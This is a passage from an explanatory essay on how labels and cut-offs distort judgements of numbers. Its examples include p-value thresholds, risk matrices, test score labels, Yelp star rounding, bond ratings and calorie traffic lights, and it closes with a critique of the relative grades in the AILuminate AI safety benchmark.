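The evidence hardly differs between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. With the same sample size and variation between patients, the estimated effect is less than 10% smaller at 0.06 than at 0.04. A statistical model that used all the answers estimated that confidence dropped by 0.29 with the plain bar, almost a third of the slider, and by 0.15 with each of the fading formats. With the plain bar, confidence also changed relatively little among the significant results before it fell, which resembles accentuation in the laboratory experiments.

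The question was about confidence in the effect, so a rule to act only on results below 0.05 would not justify the drop. The drop occurred even when people saw the exact p-value. They could see that 0.06 was close to 0.05, but they still lost more confidence than they did with the fading formats.

The averages hide large differences between people. With the plain bar, the drop was at least 0.84 of the scale for the most extreme 2.5% of participants. Specialists in statistics and machine learning showed the largest drop. Of the formats, the plain bar produced the biggest drop, yet it was one of the participants' favourites, liked about as much as the violin. They generally ranked the text last.

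The true effect among scientists may be larger than Helske and colleagues measured, because they recruited partly through online groups whose members had argued against treating a p-value of 0.05 as a dividing line, and they explained each format to participants. The fading formats began to fade exactly at the ends of the 95% interval, and they might have done better without that cut-off.

A second experiment, with 37 people, found little or no cliff. Participants compared a group that took the medicine with a group that took a placebo, each shown with its own interval. The average drop was 0.07 with plain bars and 0.01 with fading bars or smoothly shaded violins. Helske and colleagues suggest that the cliff may be more common when people compare an estimate with a fixed value, but caution that the sample was small. The graphs may also have made the cut-off harder to see. In the first experiment,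 a bar stopped short of zero at a p-value of 0.04 and crossed it at 0.06. When two groups have the same size and spread, their intervals overlap at both p-values, so nothing visible changes as the result passes 0.05.

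## Experiments with risk and quality labels

The researchers who judged p-values already knew what 0.05 meant. Patients often have to judge less familiar numbers, such as a hospital's quality score or their own risk of heart disease. Some experiments add a label to the number, some replace the number with a tier, and some keep the tiers but change their names.

### Verdicts beside hospital scores

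The quality-of-care labels that Peters and colleagues tested, described earlier, led people to use the figures more. They also led less numerate people to rely less on their mood. Medical Xpress' *Picking quality health care* (2009) quotes the researchers' warning that, without such help, the large amount of instantly available information could give irrelevant moods and emotions more influence.

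Many readers need help interpreting numbers. Trevena and colleagues cite a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk of getting a disease. A person who can't tell whether a hospital's score is good has to judge it by something else, possibly their mood at the time.

But readers who use a number more do not necessarily judge distances between numbers more accurately. Suppose two hospitals score 60 and 80 out of 100, and a reader rates them 4.5 and 5.0 on a 7-point scale. The publisher then labels scores below 70 "fair" and the rest "good", and the reader's ratings change to 4.0 and 5.5. The gap between the ratings has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5. The reader may now give every point of the score more weight, so that each adds 0.075 to the rating instead of 0.025, or each point may still add 0.025, with an extra jump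 of 1.0 at the cut-off.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having readers rate hospitals that score 72 and 78, which are both labeled "good". If every point now matters more, the gap between their ratings should grow from 0.15 to 0.45, which would mean the reader has learned something about the scale from the label. If the reader has only added a jump at 70, the gap should stay at 0.15, which would be accentuation. Comparing only hospitals that score 60 and 80 would give the same result in both cases.

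Peters and colleagues found that people used the figures more when word labels were added, but this doesn't settle whether the labels helped, particularly because the researchers added boundary lines at the same time. People also relied less on their mood, which is better evidence of a benefit because a reader's mood has nothing to do with a hospital's quality.

### "Positive" and "abnormal" test results

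The words "positive" and "abnormal" also had an effect in the experiment on test results mentioned earlier, but it is hard to say whether they made people's sense of risk more accurate.

An example that Trevena and colleagues use for a different purpose shows why. Out of every 10,000 people, 30 have bowel cancer, and a screening test is positive for 15 of those 30. It is also positive for 300 of the 9,970 people who don't have bowel cancer. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive, or 4.8%, have the disease.

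| | People | With bowel cancer | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Positive result | 315 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Negative result | 9,685 | 15 | 0.15% |

A positive result multiplies the risk of cancer by 16, which is a good reason to have another test, but only 4.8% of people who test positive have cancer. If the word "positive" makes patients much more worried, they may be responding sensibly to the increased risk, or they may think they probably have cancer. An experiment that measures only how much their worry rises can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to ask patients how likely they think they are to have cancer and compare the answers with 4.8%.

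The two labels also sound like opposites, although patients in both groups are very unlikely to have cancer. Trevena and colleagues recommend presenting this kind of information as counts of people, which are easier to understand than the equivalent conditional probabilities, such as the chance of cancer given a positive test.

### Colour bands for an infection's reproduction number

Labels don't always change how people respond. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch health ministry published the virus's reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, on its dashboard. The figure for 11 September 2020 was 1.38. In *“R” you getting this?*, Vromans, Bol and colleagues (2024) showed this figure and a written explanation to 1,168 people from a representative Dutch sample.

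Some participants also saw the number on a coloured line, which was green from 0 to 1, orange from 1 to 1.1 and red from 1.1 to 2. Some saw a tree diagram of how infections multiply, with or without the coloured line. The researchers then asked how many people 100 carriers of the virus would infect. About 56% correctly answered 138.

The coloured line had no detectable effect on people's understanding, their feelings about the number or how easy they found it to process. Assuming half the participants saw the line, the study would usually have detected a difference of about 8 percentage points in correct answers, but it could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points. People found the information more useful when it came with the tree diagram.

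The result for understanding is unsurprising, because knowing that 1.38 is "red" doesn't help anyone multiply it by 100. It is more surprising that the colour didn't change people's feelings about the number. This may be because everyone had read an explanation, or because the experiment took place in October 2020, when infections in the Netherlands were rising again and many people may already have had firm views about the virus.

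Highly numerate people reported stronger intentions to follow preventive measures, such as keeping their distance from others, after they saw the number, with or without the coloured line. The number may not have caused this either. The researchers asked about behaviour over the past seven days before showing the number and about intentions for the next month afterwards, and people often intend to do better than they have done.

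All participants judged the same value, so the experiment could not show whether the colours made two values seem further apart. The dashboard's bands would suit such a test because only one of its two cut-offs has a clear meaning. An outbreak grows when the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but there is no comparable change at 1.1.

| Reproduction number | Colour | New cases in the tenth round, from one original case |
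| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 | orange | 2.4 |
| 1.12 | red | 3.1 |
| 1.90 | red | 613 |

The table's figures apply if the reproduction number stays constant for ten rounds of infection. A reader who relied on the colours would group 1.12 with 1.90, although 1.12 is far closer to 1.09 in both value and consequences.

### What people remember of their own risk label

In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2017) watched 16 people use an online calculator from a Dutch prevention programme. The calculator estimated their risk of developing cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease within seven years. The results page gave the risk as a percentage, as a count out of 100 people and as a bar graph. It also gave a label, such as "slightly elevated", and the risk of someone of the same age without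 risk factors.

The researchers then handed participants a blank copy of the page and asked them to fill in their results.

| Part of the result | Correctly recalled by |
| --- | --- |
| Percentage | 14 of 16 |
| Count out of 100 | 6 of 16 |
| Label | 5 of 16 |
| Statement beside the bar graph | 1 of 16 |

Eye-tracking data from 11 participants showed that they looked longest at the percentage and the count but also looked at the label to some extent, so people had not simply overlooked it. Four people who misremembered the label wrote "light risk" or "small risk" instead of "slightly elevated risk". They remembered that the label was mild but forgot the word "elevated", which was meant to warn them that something was wrong.

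In interviews, the label seemed to have little effect on how people thought about their risk. They relied more on their existing beliefs, their family's medical history and comparisons with people like themselves. One woman had a risk of 12%, which the calculator labelled "slightly elevated". She said it meant nothing to her because she lived healthily and was never ill.

The calculator also gave the label "slightly elevated" to a 45-year-old with a risk of 5% and a 52-year-old with a risk of 7%. Each of these women might find it useful to know that her risk is higher than it should be. But anyone who compared only their labels would miss that one woman's risk was more than twice another's.

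This is weak evidence that labels don't matter. All 16 people saw a label, so nobody knows how they would have reacted without one. They had also answered a newspaper advertisement, and 13 were women. A label could also change someone's impression of a number even if they later forgot the exact words.

A larger body of interviews suggests that an official label may have little effect because people think about their risk in categories of their own. *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide* (Fielden, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reviewed interview studies with a total of 629 women, most of whom had a family history of breast cancer or a known genetic mutation. Most women described their risk in their own terms, such as "high risk", "vulnerable" or "no higher than anyone else". Only 2 of 24 women in one study and 5 of 60 in another volunteered anything like a probability,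 such as "one in three".

The women based these categories partly on their relatives' experiences of cancer. If a woman has already decided that she is "high risk" because her mother had the disease, she will weigh a calculator's label against that belief. Few people have a comparable belief about a hospital they have never visited. This could explain why labels influenced judgements of hospitals in one set of studies but seemed to have little effect on judgements of personal risk in another, though no experiment here compared the two.

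People can still adopt official categories. In one study that Fielden and colleagues reviewed, women's own categories largely matched the ones professionals had given them, and women with mutations in the BRCA genes, which greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, wanted health professionals to give them a risk label. Fielden and colleagues conclude that clinicians should help patients form more accurate and nuanced categories, since people will think in categories anyway.

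### Tiers in place of numbers

Trials of decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments, add to the evidence against omitting numerical estimates. In a review that Trevena and colleagues describe, people whose decision aid included estimates of the chances were 1.7 times as likely to perceive the risks accurately as people who received no estimates (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). For example, if 40% of people would perceive a risk accurately without the estimates, 68% would with them. The benefit was larger when the estimates were numbers than when they were words.

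These trials measured how accurately people perceived individual risks. Risk matrices provide a better test of whether people can judge the distance between tiers, because users have to compare hazards or decide which of two improvements is larger. Louis Anthony Cox's mathematical criticisms apply even to someone who reads a matrix perfectly. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) studied how well members of the public read matrices.

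Their matrices resembled the one in the UK's National Risk Register, a government assessment of threats to the country. That matrix has five tiers of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The experiments also used five tiers of impact, from "limited" and "minor" to "catastrophic". Each tier stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one below, but a typical matrix numbers the tiers from 1 to 5.

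Suppose one flood defence moves a risk from likelihood tier 4 to tier 3, and another moves a different risk from tier 2 to tier 1. If both risks start and finish in the middle of their tiers, the first falls from 15% to 3%, a drop of 12 percentage points, and the second falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, a drop of half a point. Someone who treats the tier numbers as ordinary numbers will think the two defences are equally effective, because each lowers its risk by one tier.

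Even scientists struggle with logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by the same amount. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of American ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people in Britain read about hypothetical floods. Participants who used a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 6.8 of 8 basic questions, such as which of two risks had the greater impact. They correctly answered only 7.6 of 18 harder questions, which asked how many times more likely one risk was than another or which risk had fallen by more. People who read a short text instead of a matrix averaged 7.2 on the harder questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

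Guessing would have earned an average of 5 points on the harder questions, because 12 of them had three possible answers and 6 had six. People using the standard matrix therefore did only slightly better than chance at judging distances, even though they could usually read off a tier or tell which risk was higher.

### Renumbering the same tiers

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested a simple remedy. Half of the participants saw tiers numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw the same tiers numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each tier was five times as great as the one before, so the new numbers added no information and only made the ratio harder to forget.

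With the new numbers, the average score on the 18 harder questions rose from 7.6 to 10.4, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People's advantage over guessing doubled, from 2.6 points to 5.4, but they still got 42% of the answers wrong.

Sutherland and colleagues tried two other changes at the same time. One made the rows and columns wider towards the high-risk corner, to remind readers that the steps get larger. The other moved the explanation of each tier from a separate key onto the axes. They also tested text versions, which put the explanation either in a key or in the sentences themselves. The table gives average scores out of 18.

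| Version | Tiers numbered 1 to 5 | Tiers numbered 1 to 625 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, explanation on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Widening cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Widening cells, explanation on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, explanation in the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The numbers on the tiers affected scores far more than anything else did. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the researchers' institute, reports scores of 7 out of 18 for the usual kind of matrix and 11 out of 18 for the redesigned one. The redesign in the table's last matrix row combines all three changes, but renumbering the tiers of a standard matrix alone achieves about four-fifths of the improvement. People who read a text with the new numbers and a separate key did as well as people who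 used most of the matrices.

Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed. To work out how many times more likely one risk was than another, people with the new labels could divide 125 by 25, while the others had to remember the rule about multiplying by five. But the new labels still had a clear effect when the researchers left those questions out.

The remaining questions may have been ambiguous. In the flood defence example, both risks fall by about four-fifths, so a person who thinks in proportions could reasonably call the decreases equal. Labels that drop from 125 to 25 and from 5 to 1 encourage people to subtract instead. If the test included pairs like this, the new labels may have helped partly by showing people which kind of decrease to compare.

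The new labels had few disadvantages. Scores on the basic questions fell slightly, from 4.8 to 4.7 out of 6, perhaps because people found the numbers unfamiliar. Overall, 42% of participants preferred labels from 1 to 5 and 35% preferred 1 to 625, but those who had used the new labels were evenly split. Among the 369 participants who had used risk matrices before, the new labels raised the average score on the harder questions from 7.9 to 9.9.

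A label of "625" could also make a rough assessment look precise. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this but think vague words are worse. They point out that intelligence analysts have used "serious possibility" to mean odds anywhere from 20/80 to 80/20. "Limited" and "minor" have a similar problem, because the words themselves don't show which is more serious.

The cut-offs were the same in every version, so the improvement came from the labels. Publishers who have to use tiers can therefore make the distances between them easier to judge by changing only the labels. None of the participants saw exact probabilities, so the experiments can't show how much worse people judge risk when a matrix replaces numbers with tiers.

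### Colours that cross a matrix

Many organisations also colour the cells of their matrices, often green, amber and red, which groups them into a few broader tiers. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether these colours make people value some reductions in risk more than others. In two randomised experiments, people chose between reductions or stated how much they would pay for them. They found preliminary evidence that people valued reductions more when they moved a risk across a colour boundary.

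Favouring projects that change a risk's colour can lead to bad choices. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and impact as 1, 5, 25, 125 or 625, and the size of a risk is the product of the two. One project would reduce a risk from 625 to 125, both of which are amber. Another project at the same price would reduce a different risk from 125 to 25, which takes it from amber to green. A person drawn to the change of colour may choose the second project, although the first removes five times as much risk.

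The effect appeared only among more numerate people, or was stronger among them. This is unexpected because Trevena and colleagues associate low numeracy with greater susceptibility to labels on quantitative results. Less numerate people may have found the matrices so hard to use that their choices were close to random, which would hide any effect of colour. More numerate people may also pay closer attention to the matrix and so be more likely to notice that a risk has changed colour.

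Of the label studies described here, this one is most like Wang's experiments with movable cut-offs, because it tests whether a boundary changes how much people value an otherwise similar improvement. But the colours also suggest a verdict, because people associate green with safety and red with danger. A version in shades of blue, like Wang's yoghurt labels, would help to separate the effect of the boundary from the effect of these associations.

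Paying extra to cross a boundary is sensible if an organisation has to act on every amber risk but can leave green ones alone. Proto and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, discuss matrices that communicate such action standards, and note that the colours may be arbitrary when no clear numerical cut-off separates the categories. They advise designers to consider leaving colour out if the aim is to inform people without bias, particularly when users are likely to be good with numbers and have no training in risk matrices.

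## Field studies of behaviour at cut-offs

Few people in the experiments on labels had much to gain or lose. Field researchers can study decisions that matter more, such as whether to go to college. They usually can't choose who gets which tier, so they look for situations in which people end up in different tiers almost by chance.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Students labelled "Advanced" on a maths test generally know more maths than students labelled "Proficient", so if they go to college at a higher rate, the reason could be their ability and not the label. Regression discontinuity, the method behind the earlier example of scholarships and earnings, avoids this problem by comparing students who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. If one lucky guess separates the two groups, they should be alike on average in everything except the label.

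Researchers rarely have enough students right at the cut-off, so they include students a few points away. College attendance rises with scores anyway, and they have to allow for this. They fit one straight line to the students below the cut-off and another to the students above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off:

probability of attending = *a* + *b* × distance + *c* × above + *d* × distance × above

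Distance is the score minus the cut-off, and "above" is 1 for students at or above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The effect of the better label is *c*. Researchers must also choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cut-off a student can be and still be included. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because it leaves few students. If the bandwidth is wide, a straight line may fit badly, and a curve in the data can look like a jump.

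The method assumes that attendance would rise smoothly through the cut-off without labels, and that nothing else changes there. If a scholarship starts at the same score, *c* measures the combined effect of the label and the scholarship. The method also assumes that people can't control exactly which side of the cut-off they land on.

Manipulation breaks this last assumption. Suppose 100 restaurants have customer ratings just below a cut-off and 100 have ratings just above it. In each group, 20 restaurants have ambitious owners and sell out on 80% of evenings, while the others sell out on 30%, whatever their rating. The 20 ambitious owners below the cut-off get friends to post good reviews, which lifts their ratings above the cut-off. The 80 restaurants left below sell out on 30% of evenings, and the 120 above sell out on 47%. A researcher would credit the better rating with a gain of 17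 percentage points, although the rating had no effect.

The uneven numbers, 80 and 120, would be a warning. Researchers therefore check whether cases bunch just above a cut-off, and whether characteristics that the tier can't have affected, such as a student's sex, change suddenly there.

### Test labels and college attendance

Between 2003 and 2007, Massachusetts gave students a score from 200 to 280 on its maths test, along with a confidence interval and one of four labels. A score of 258 was labelled "Proficient" and a score of 260 "Advanced". In *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2016) used regression discontinuity to test whether these labels affected decisions about college among students from low-income families in the state's 22 urban school districts.

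At the cut-offs the researchers chose, the label had no official consequences for students. The state treated students on both sides of each cut-off alike and did not give colleges the information. The "Advanced" label could qualify some 10th graders for a state scholarship, but they left out students whose eligibility depended on it.

The table gives estimates from the study's 2011 working paper, *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*. The outcome is whether students attended college within a year of their class's high school graduation.

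| Test | Labels compared | Effect of better label, percentage points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8th grade | Needs Improvement, Warning | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 8th grade | Proficient, Needs Improvement | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 8th grade | Advanced, Proficient | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 10th grade | Proficient, Needs Improvement | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10th grade | Advanced, Proficient | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Only the last estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.024). The effect is large, since fewer than 60% of the students near that cut-off went to college. The effect of avoiding the "Warning" label in 8th grade is just short of significance (p = 0.056).

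Students answered a survey about their plans before taking the 10th-grade test. Among those who did not plan to attend a four-year college, the "Advanced" label raised college attendance by 9.9 percentage points, from about 39% to 49%, with a standard error of 3.3. Among those who did plan to, the estimate was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Papay and colleagues expected this pattern because students with weaker beliefs about their own ability should respond more to new information. But the two estimates differ by 7.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 if the estimates are independent. So the evidence that the label affected students without college plans is stronger than the evidence that it affected them more than students with college plans.

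The estimated effect also depends on the bandwidth. The researchers used a statistical rule to choose a bandwidth of 8 points on the test's raw scores, then tried bandwidths up to 2 points narrower or wider. The estimated effect of "Advanced" ranged from 1.6 to 5.1 points for all students and from 5.7 to 9.9 for those without college plans. In both cases, the chosen bandwidth gave the largest of the five estimates. Labels on another 11th-grade exam had no clear effect on what students did after high school, and most of those estimates also changed with the bandwidth.

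Manipulation is an unlikely explanation for the Massachusetts results. The state set the cut-offs after students had taken the test, using a complicated formula that gave different cut-offs each year. The researchers found no bunching in the raw scores and no sudden change in students' recorded characteristics. The published 200-to-280 scores did bunch, but only because the state converted several raw scores to the same published score. In 2004, for example, it converted raw scores of 23, 24, 25 and 26 all to 220, the lowest passing score.

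A student who understood the report would have learned almost the same thing from a score of 258 as from 260. The jump therefore suggests that somebody gave the label too much weight, which resembles the accentuation in the laboratory experiments. That person may have been a teacher, rather than the student, who saw only the labels and encouraged the "Advanced" students, which would be a reasonable response to incomplete information. Papay and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect, because teachers are unlikely to know which students plan to go to college.

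A jump at a cut-off also can't show whether the better label encouraged students or the worse one discouraged them, so Papay and colleagues looked at earlier test results. Among 8th graders who had previously scored "Needs Improvement" or higher, being labelled "Needs Improvement" instead of "Warning" raised later college attendance by 10.8 percentage points (standard error 2.2). Among those who had previously scored "Warning", it made no detectable difference. The researchers take this to mean that dropping into "Warning" discouraged students but climbing out of it did not encourage them. They think encouragement mattered more at the higher cut-offs.

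It is surprising that the study found no effect at the "Proficient" cut-off, because federal law judged schools by their share of proficient students. Papay and colleagues suggest that schools may have given extra attention to students on both sides of that cut-off, which could have hidden an effect of the label. Students may also have found the middle labels less meaningful than the extreme ones.

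### Stars rounded to the nearest half

Massachusetts students could see their score as well as the label, but people choosing a restaurant on the review site Yelp saw only an average rating rounded to the nearest half star. Restaurants averaging 3.24 and 3.26 therefore appeared half a star apart, at 3 and 3.5 stars.

Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used these rounding points to estimate how ratings affect demand. According to PhocusWire's *The power of reviews*, they combined the ratings of 328 San Francisco restaurants with data on whether each had a table for four available on Thursday, Friday and Saturday evenings. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, a 49% increase, which implies a rise from about 39% of the time to 58%.

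Selling out is itself a cut-off, so the sell-out figure can overstate the effect on business. A restaurant that goes from one free table to none counts as newly sold out, although it has gained only one booking. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, which also uses Yelp's rounding points, finds that a full extra star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. If the effect is proportional, half a star would raise revenue by about 2.5% to 4.5%.

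These jumps are not good evidence that diners misjudged anything. If averages are spread evenly, restaurants shown with 3.5 stars are half a star better on average than restaurants shown with 3. A diner who sees only the rounded ratings has good reason to prefer the first group, and cannot know that a particular pair differs by only 0.02 because the rounding hides it. Diners might also exaggerate the value of half a star, but a researcher would have to compare their choices with those of people who saw the exact averages to find out.

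Other results suggest that diners were using the stars as information. Yang (2012) reports that Anderson and Magruder found no significant effect for restaurants that guidebooks or newspaper lists had already rated. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* finds no effect on chain restaurants, which diners probably know already. If diners simply liked the look of an extra half star, it should have helped these restaurants too.

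### The reward for crossing a cut-off

Suppose a restaurant has 200 reviews averaging 3.24. Two more five-star reviews would raise the average to 3.26 and the displayed rating from 3 to 3.5. If the restaurant is typical, Anderson and Magruder's estimate implies that it would then sell out 19 percentage points more often. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging exactly 3.00 would need 29 more five-star reviews to reach the same displayed rating.

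An owner just below the rounding point therefore has a strong reason to post fake reviews or ask friends for real-looking ones. The incentive isn't entirely harmful, because the owner could also earn better reviews by improving the food. But it is badly distributed, because a restaurant in the middle of a half-star band gains little from a small improvement. *Social learning and local consumption amenities* (Anenberg, Kuang and Kung, 2022) used regression discontinuity to show that restaurants with low Yelp ratings were also more likely to close, especially in areas where many people used the site.

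Anderson and Magruder recognised that fake reviews could undermine their method. They found no sign that restaurants had manipulated their ratings in a way that would explain the jump. Owners may still post fake reviews without aiming precisely at a rounding point, but these would raise ratings on both sides of it.

A site can reduce the reward for crossing a cut-off by publishing more precise ratings. If Yelp showed averages to one decimal place, the restaurant with two extra reviews would move only from 3.2 to 3.3.

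### Splitting bond ratings into finer tiers

The credit rating agency Moody's grades bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by the risk that the borrower will not repay. Until 1982, many bonds with different risks shared a grade such as "A". Moody's then divided these grades into numbered steps, so that an "A" bond became "A1", "A2" or "A3", with A1 the safest. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, date the change to 26 April and call it the first refinement in the agency's 73 years of rating bonds.

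It is hard to learn from ordinary rating changes, because an agency usually changes a rating when something has happened to the borrower, and investors may be reacting to the same news. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, point out that Moody's switch to finer tiers avoided this problem. Moody's applied it to all bonds at once and without warning, and nothing about the borrowers' risk had changed. The researchers looked at how prices moved when the switch happened. They did not compare bonds on either side of a cut-off, so this is not a regression discontinuity study.

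When a bond's new rating was better than investors expected, the value of the company's debt rose and the value of its shares fell. When it was worse, the reverse happened. The total value of the company did not change.

News that a company is less risky can hurt its shareholders. Suppose a company owes 100 and is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. Lenders will get 50 or 100, an average of 75, and shareholders will get the rest, 0 or 50, an average of 25. If investors learn that the company is safer and will be worth either 80 or 120, the lenders' average rises to 90 and the shareholders' falls to 10, although the company is still worth 100 on average. The price changes that Kliger and Sarig found are what one would expect if investors had learned about companies' risk but not about their average prospects.

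Liu and colleagues also found a statistically significant change in yields for bonds whose ratings went down. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls.

The simplest explanation for the price changes is that the "A" rating had concealed differences between bonds that investors cared about and had not fully worked out for themselves. Coarse tiers lose this kind of information, as when scores of 21 and 39 are both labelled "medium". The price changes do not show that investors misjudged the distances between tiers. Investors might have overreacted to a "3" after the letter, but testing this would require comparing the price changes with how often the bonds later defaulted.

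Investors may also respond to a rating because of official rules. If a regulator forbids a pension fund to hold bonds below a certain grade, the fund has to sell when a bond falls below it, whatever its managers think of the risk. Such rules are a less likely explanation here than for an ordinary downgrade, because splitting a grade does not move a bond across a limit set at the edge of that grade. They can't explain the response to the first corporate bond ratings, which John Moody published in 1909, when ratings had no regulatory consequences. Moody based these ratings largely on public information, yet *The Value of Ratings* finds that yields rose on bonds he rated lower than their market prices implied.

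### Traffic lights beside calorie counts

Moody's gave investors more detail than they had before, whereas traffic-light labels on a menu that already lists calorie counts add a coarse tier to an exact number. Missing information therefore can't explain a change in what diners order.

Ellison, Lusk and Davis, in *The Effect of Calorie Labels on Caloric Intake and Restaurant Revenue*, ran experiments in two restaurants. In the first, 824 diners ordered from the usual menu, and 1,327 later diners ordered from a menu with calorie counts. The counts alone had little or no effect on the average order, which went from 622 to 627 calories. If each diner's order is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 calories to a rise of about 22.

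In the second restaurant, some diners got an ordinary menu, some got calorie counts, and some got calorie counts with a coloured light. Green meant up to 400 calories, yellow 401 to 800, and red more than 800. The counts alone again had no significant effect, but adding the lights reduced the average order by 67.8 calories. *The Impact of Restaurant Calorie Labels on Food Choice* (2014), by the same researchers, used a statistical model of diners' choices to compare the labels with a 10% tax on high-calorie dishes and a 10% subsidy on low-calorie ones. In a blog post, *Effects of restaurant menu labels*, Lusk reports that the traffic lights were the only one of these measures whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

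The lights may have worked because diners found colours easier to use than numbers, or because they read green as a recommendation. Wang objected that diners might have taken green to mean "healthy" in general. That reading is natural, since VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein themselves describe traffic lights in *Calorie Label Formats* as marking healthy, marginal and unhealthy levels of a nutrient. But a 390-calorie soup can be very salty. A diner who took its green light to mean "healthy" would be right that it was low in calories but wrong to conclude that it was good for the heart.

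The restaurant experiment compared whole menus, so it also does not show that people exaggerated the difference between a dish with 390 calories and one with 410. The lights could have reduced orders by steering people away from dishes with 1,000 calories. To isolate the effect of the cut-off, the restaurant would have to give different diners different cut-offs, as the bakeries in Wang's cupcake experiment did.

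The placement of cut-offs is partly a matter of choice. VanEpps and colleagues ran a similar experiment with employees of Humana, a health care company, who ordered lunch through a website. They gave a red light to meals above 550 calories, so a 600-calorie meal that was yellow in the restaurant would have been red at Humana.

Researchers randomly assigned employees ordering lunch to see no labels, calorie counts, traffic-light labels or both. Each kind of label cut the calories in an order by about 10%, and the combination did no better than either label alone. People who saw only the traffic lights could not tell a 560-calorie meal from a 950-calorie one, yet they cut their calories about as much as people who saw the numbers. Three tiers may be enough for someone who only wants a lighter lunch.

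The Humana and restaurant results conflict on whether adding a light to a number has any further effect. The Humana study may have been too small to detect a modest extra effect, because the researchers had planned for about 385 participants and 1,500 orders in the first four weeks but got 249 and 803. The setting may also matter, since people ordering online had time to read the numbers, while restaurant diners may have had less time or been distracted by company.

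In a survey that Lusk quotes, 42% of diners wanted menus with calorie counts alone, and only 27.5% wanted traffic-light labels as well. The researchers suggested that people may like having more information but dislike being told what to eat.

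## Risk tiers in reports on AI models

Diners in the restaurant experiment could compare a coloured light with the calorie count beside it. A company choosing a chatbot may have less information. The overview in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Mistral Large with output moderation as "Very Good" and two smaller models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, as "Good", but doesn't give the percentages behind these grades. The cut-offs are public, so readers can work out the range of percentages each grade covers.

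### AILuminate's relative grades

To grade a system's safety, MLCommons gives it 12,000 confidential prompts covering twelve hazards, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. Other AI models judge which responses break the benchmark's rules, and the system's score is the percentage that do. The grade depends mainly on how this score compares with a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" models (those with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters) and uses the higher of their two percentages.

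MLCommons lists the current safety benchmark as version 1.0, although TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* labels the release that added French version 1.1. The table shows the cut-offs and what they would mean if the reference system broke the rules in 2% or 1% of its responses.

| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | Range if the reference is 2% | Range if the reference is 1% |
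| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | fixed cut-off | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half as many | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | at least 3 times as many | 6% or more | 3% or more |

With a reference rate of 2%, systems with violation rates of 1.1% and 2.9% are both "Good", while one at 3.1% is "Fair". On 12,000 prompts, these systems give 132, 348 and 372 violating responses. The two "Good" systems are 216 responses apart, but the worse of them is only 24 from the "Fair" one. Measurement error could easily reverse the order of those last two.

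If the small models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, the system at 1.1% stays "Good", the one at 2.9% drops to "Fair" and the one at 3.1% drops to "Poor", although none has changed. Over the same period, a system whose rate falls from 2% to 1% stays "Good". Grades from different dates therefore show how a system compares with the best small models of the time, but readers could mistake them for a trend in the system itself. A moving reference raises the standard as technology improves, but if the reference rate fell to 0.2%, "Very Good" and "Excellent" would both start at 0.1%, so "Very Good" would disappear.

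Under relative grading, a system can get a better grade on one hazard than on another in the same report, even if it produces violating responses more often on the first. This can happen because each grade compares the system's rate of violating responses with a reference system's rate for the same hazard. If the reference rate is 4% for defamation and 0.5% for privacy, a system with rates of 5% and 1% is graded "Good" on defamation and "Fair" on privacy, although it produces violating responses five times as often on defamation.

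The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness in one area that the hazard grades would show. An overall rate of 2% means 240 violating responses, and if all of them were about the same hazard, the rate for that hazard would be 24%.

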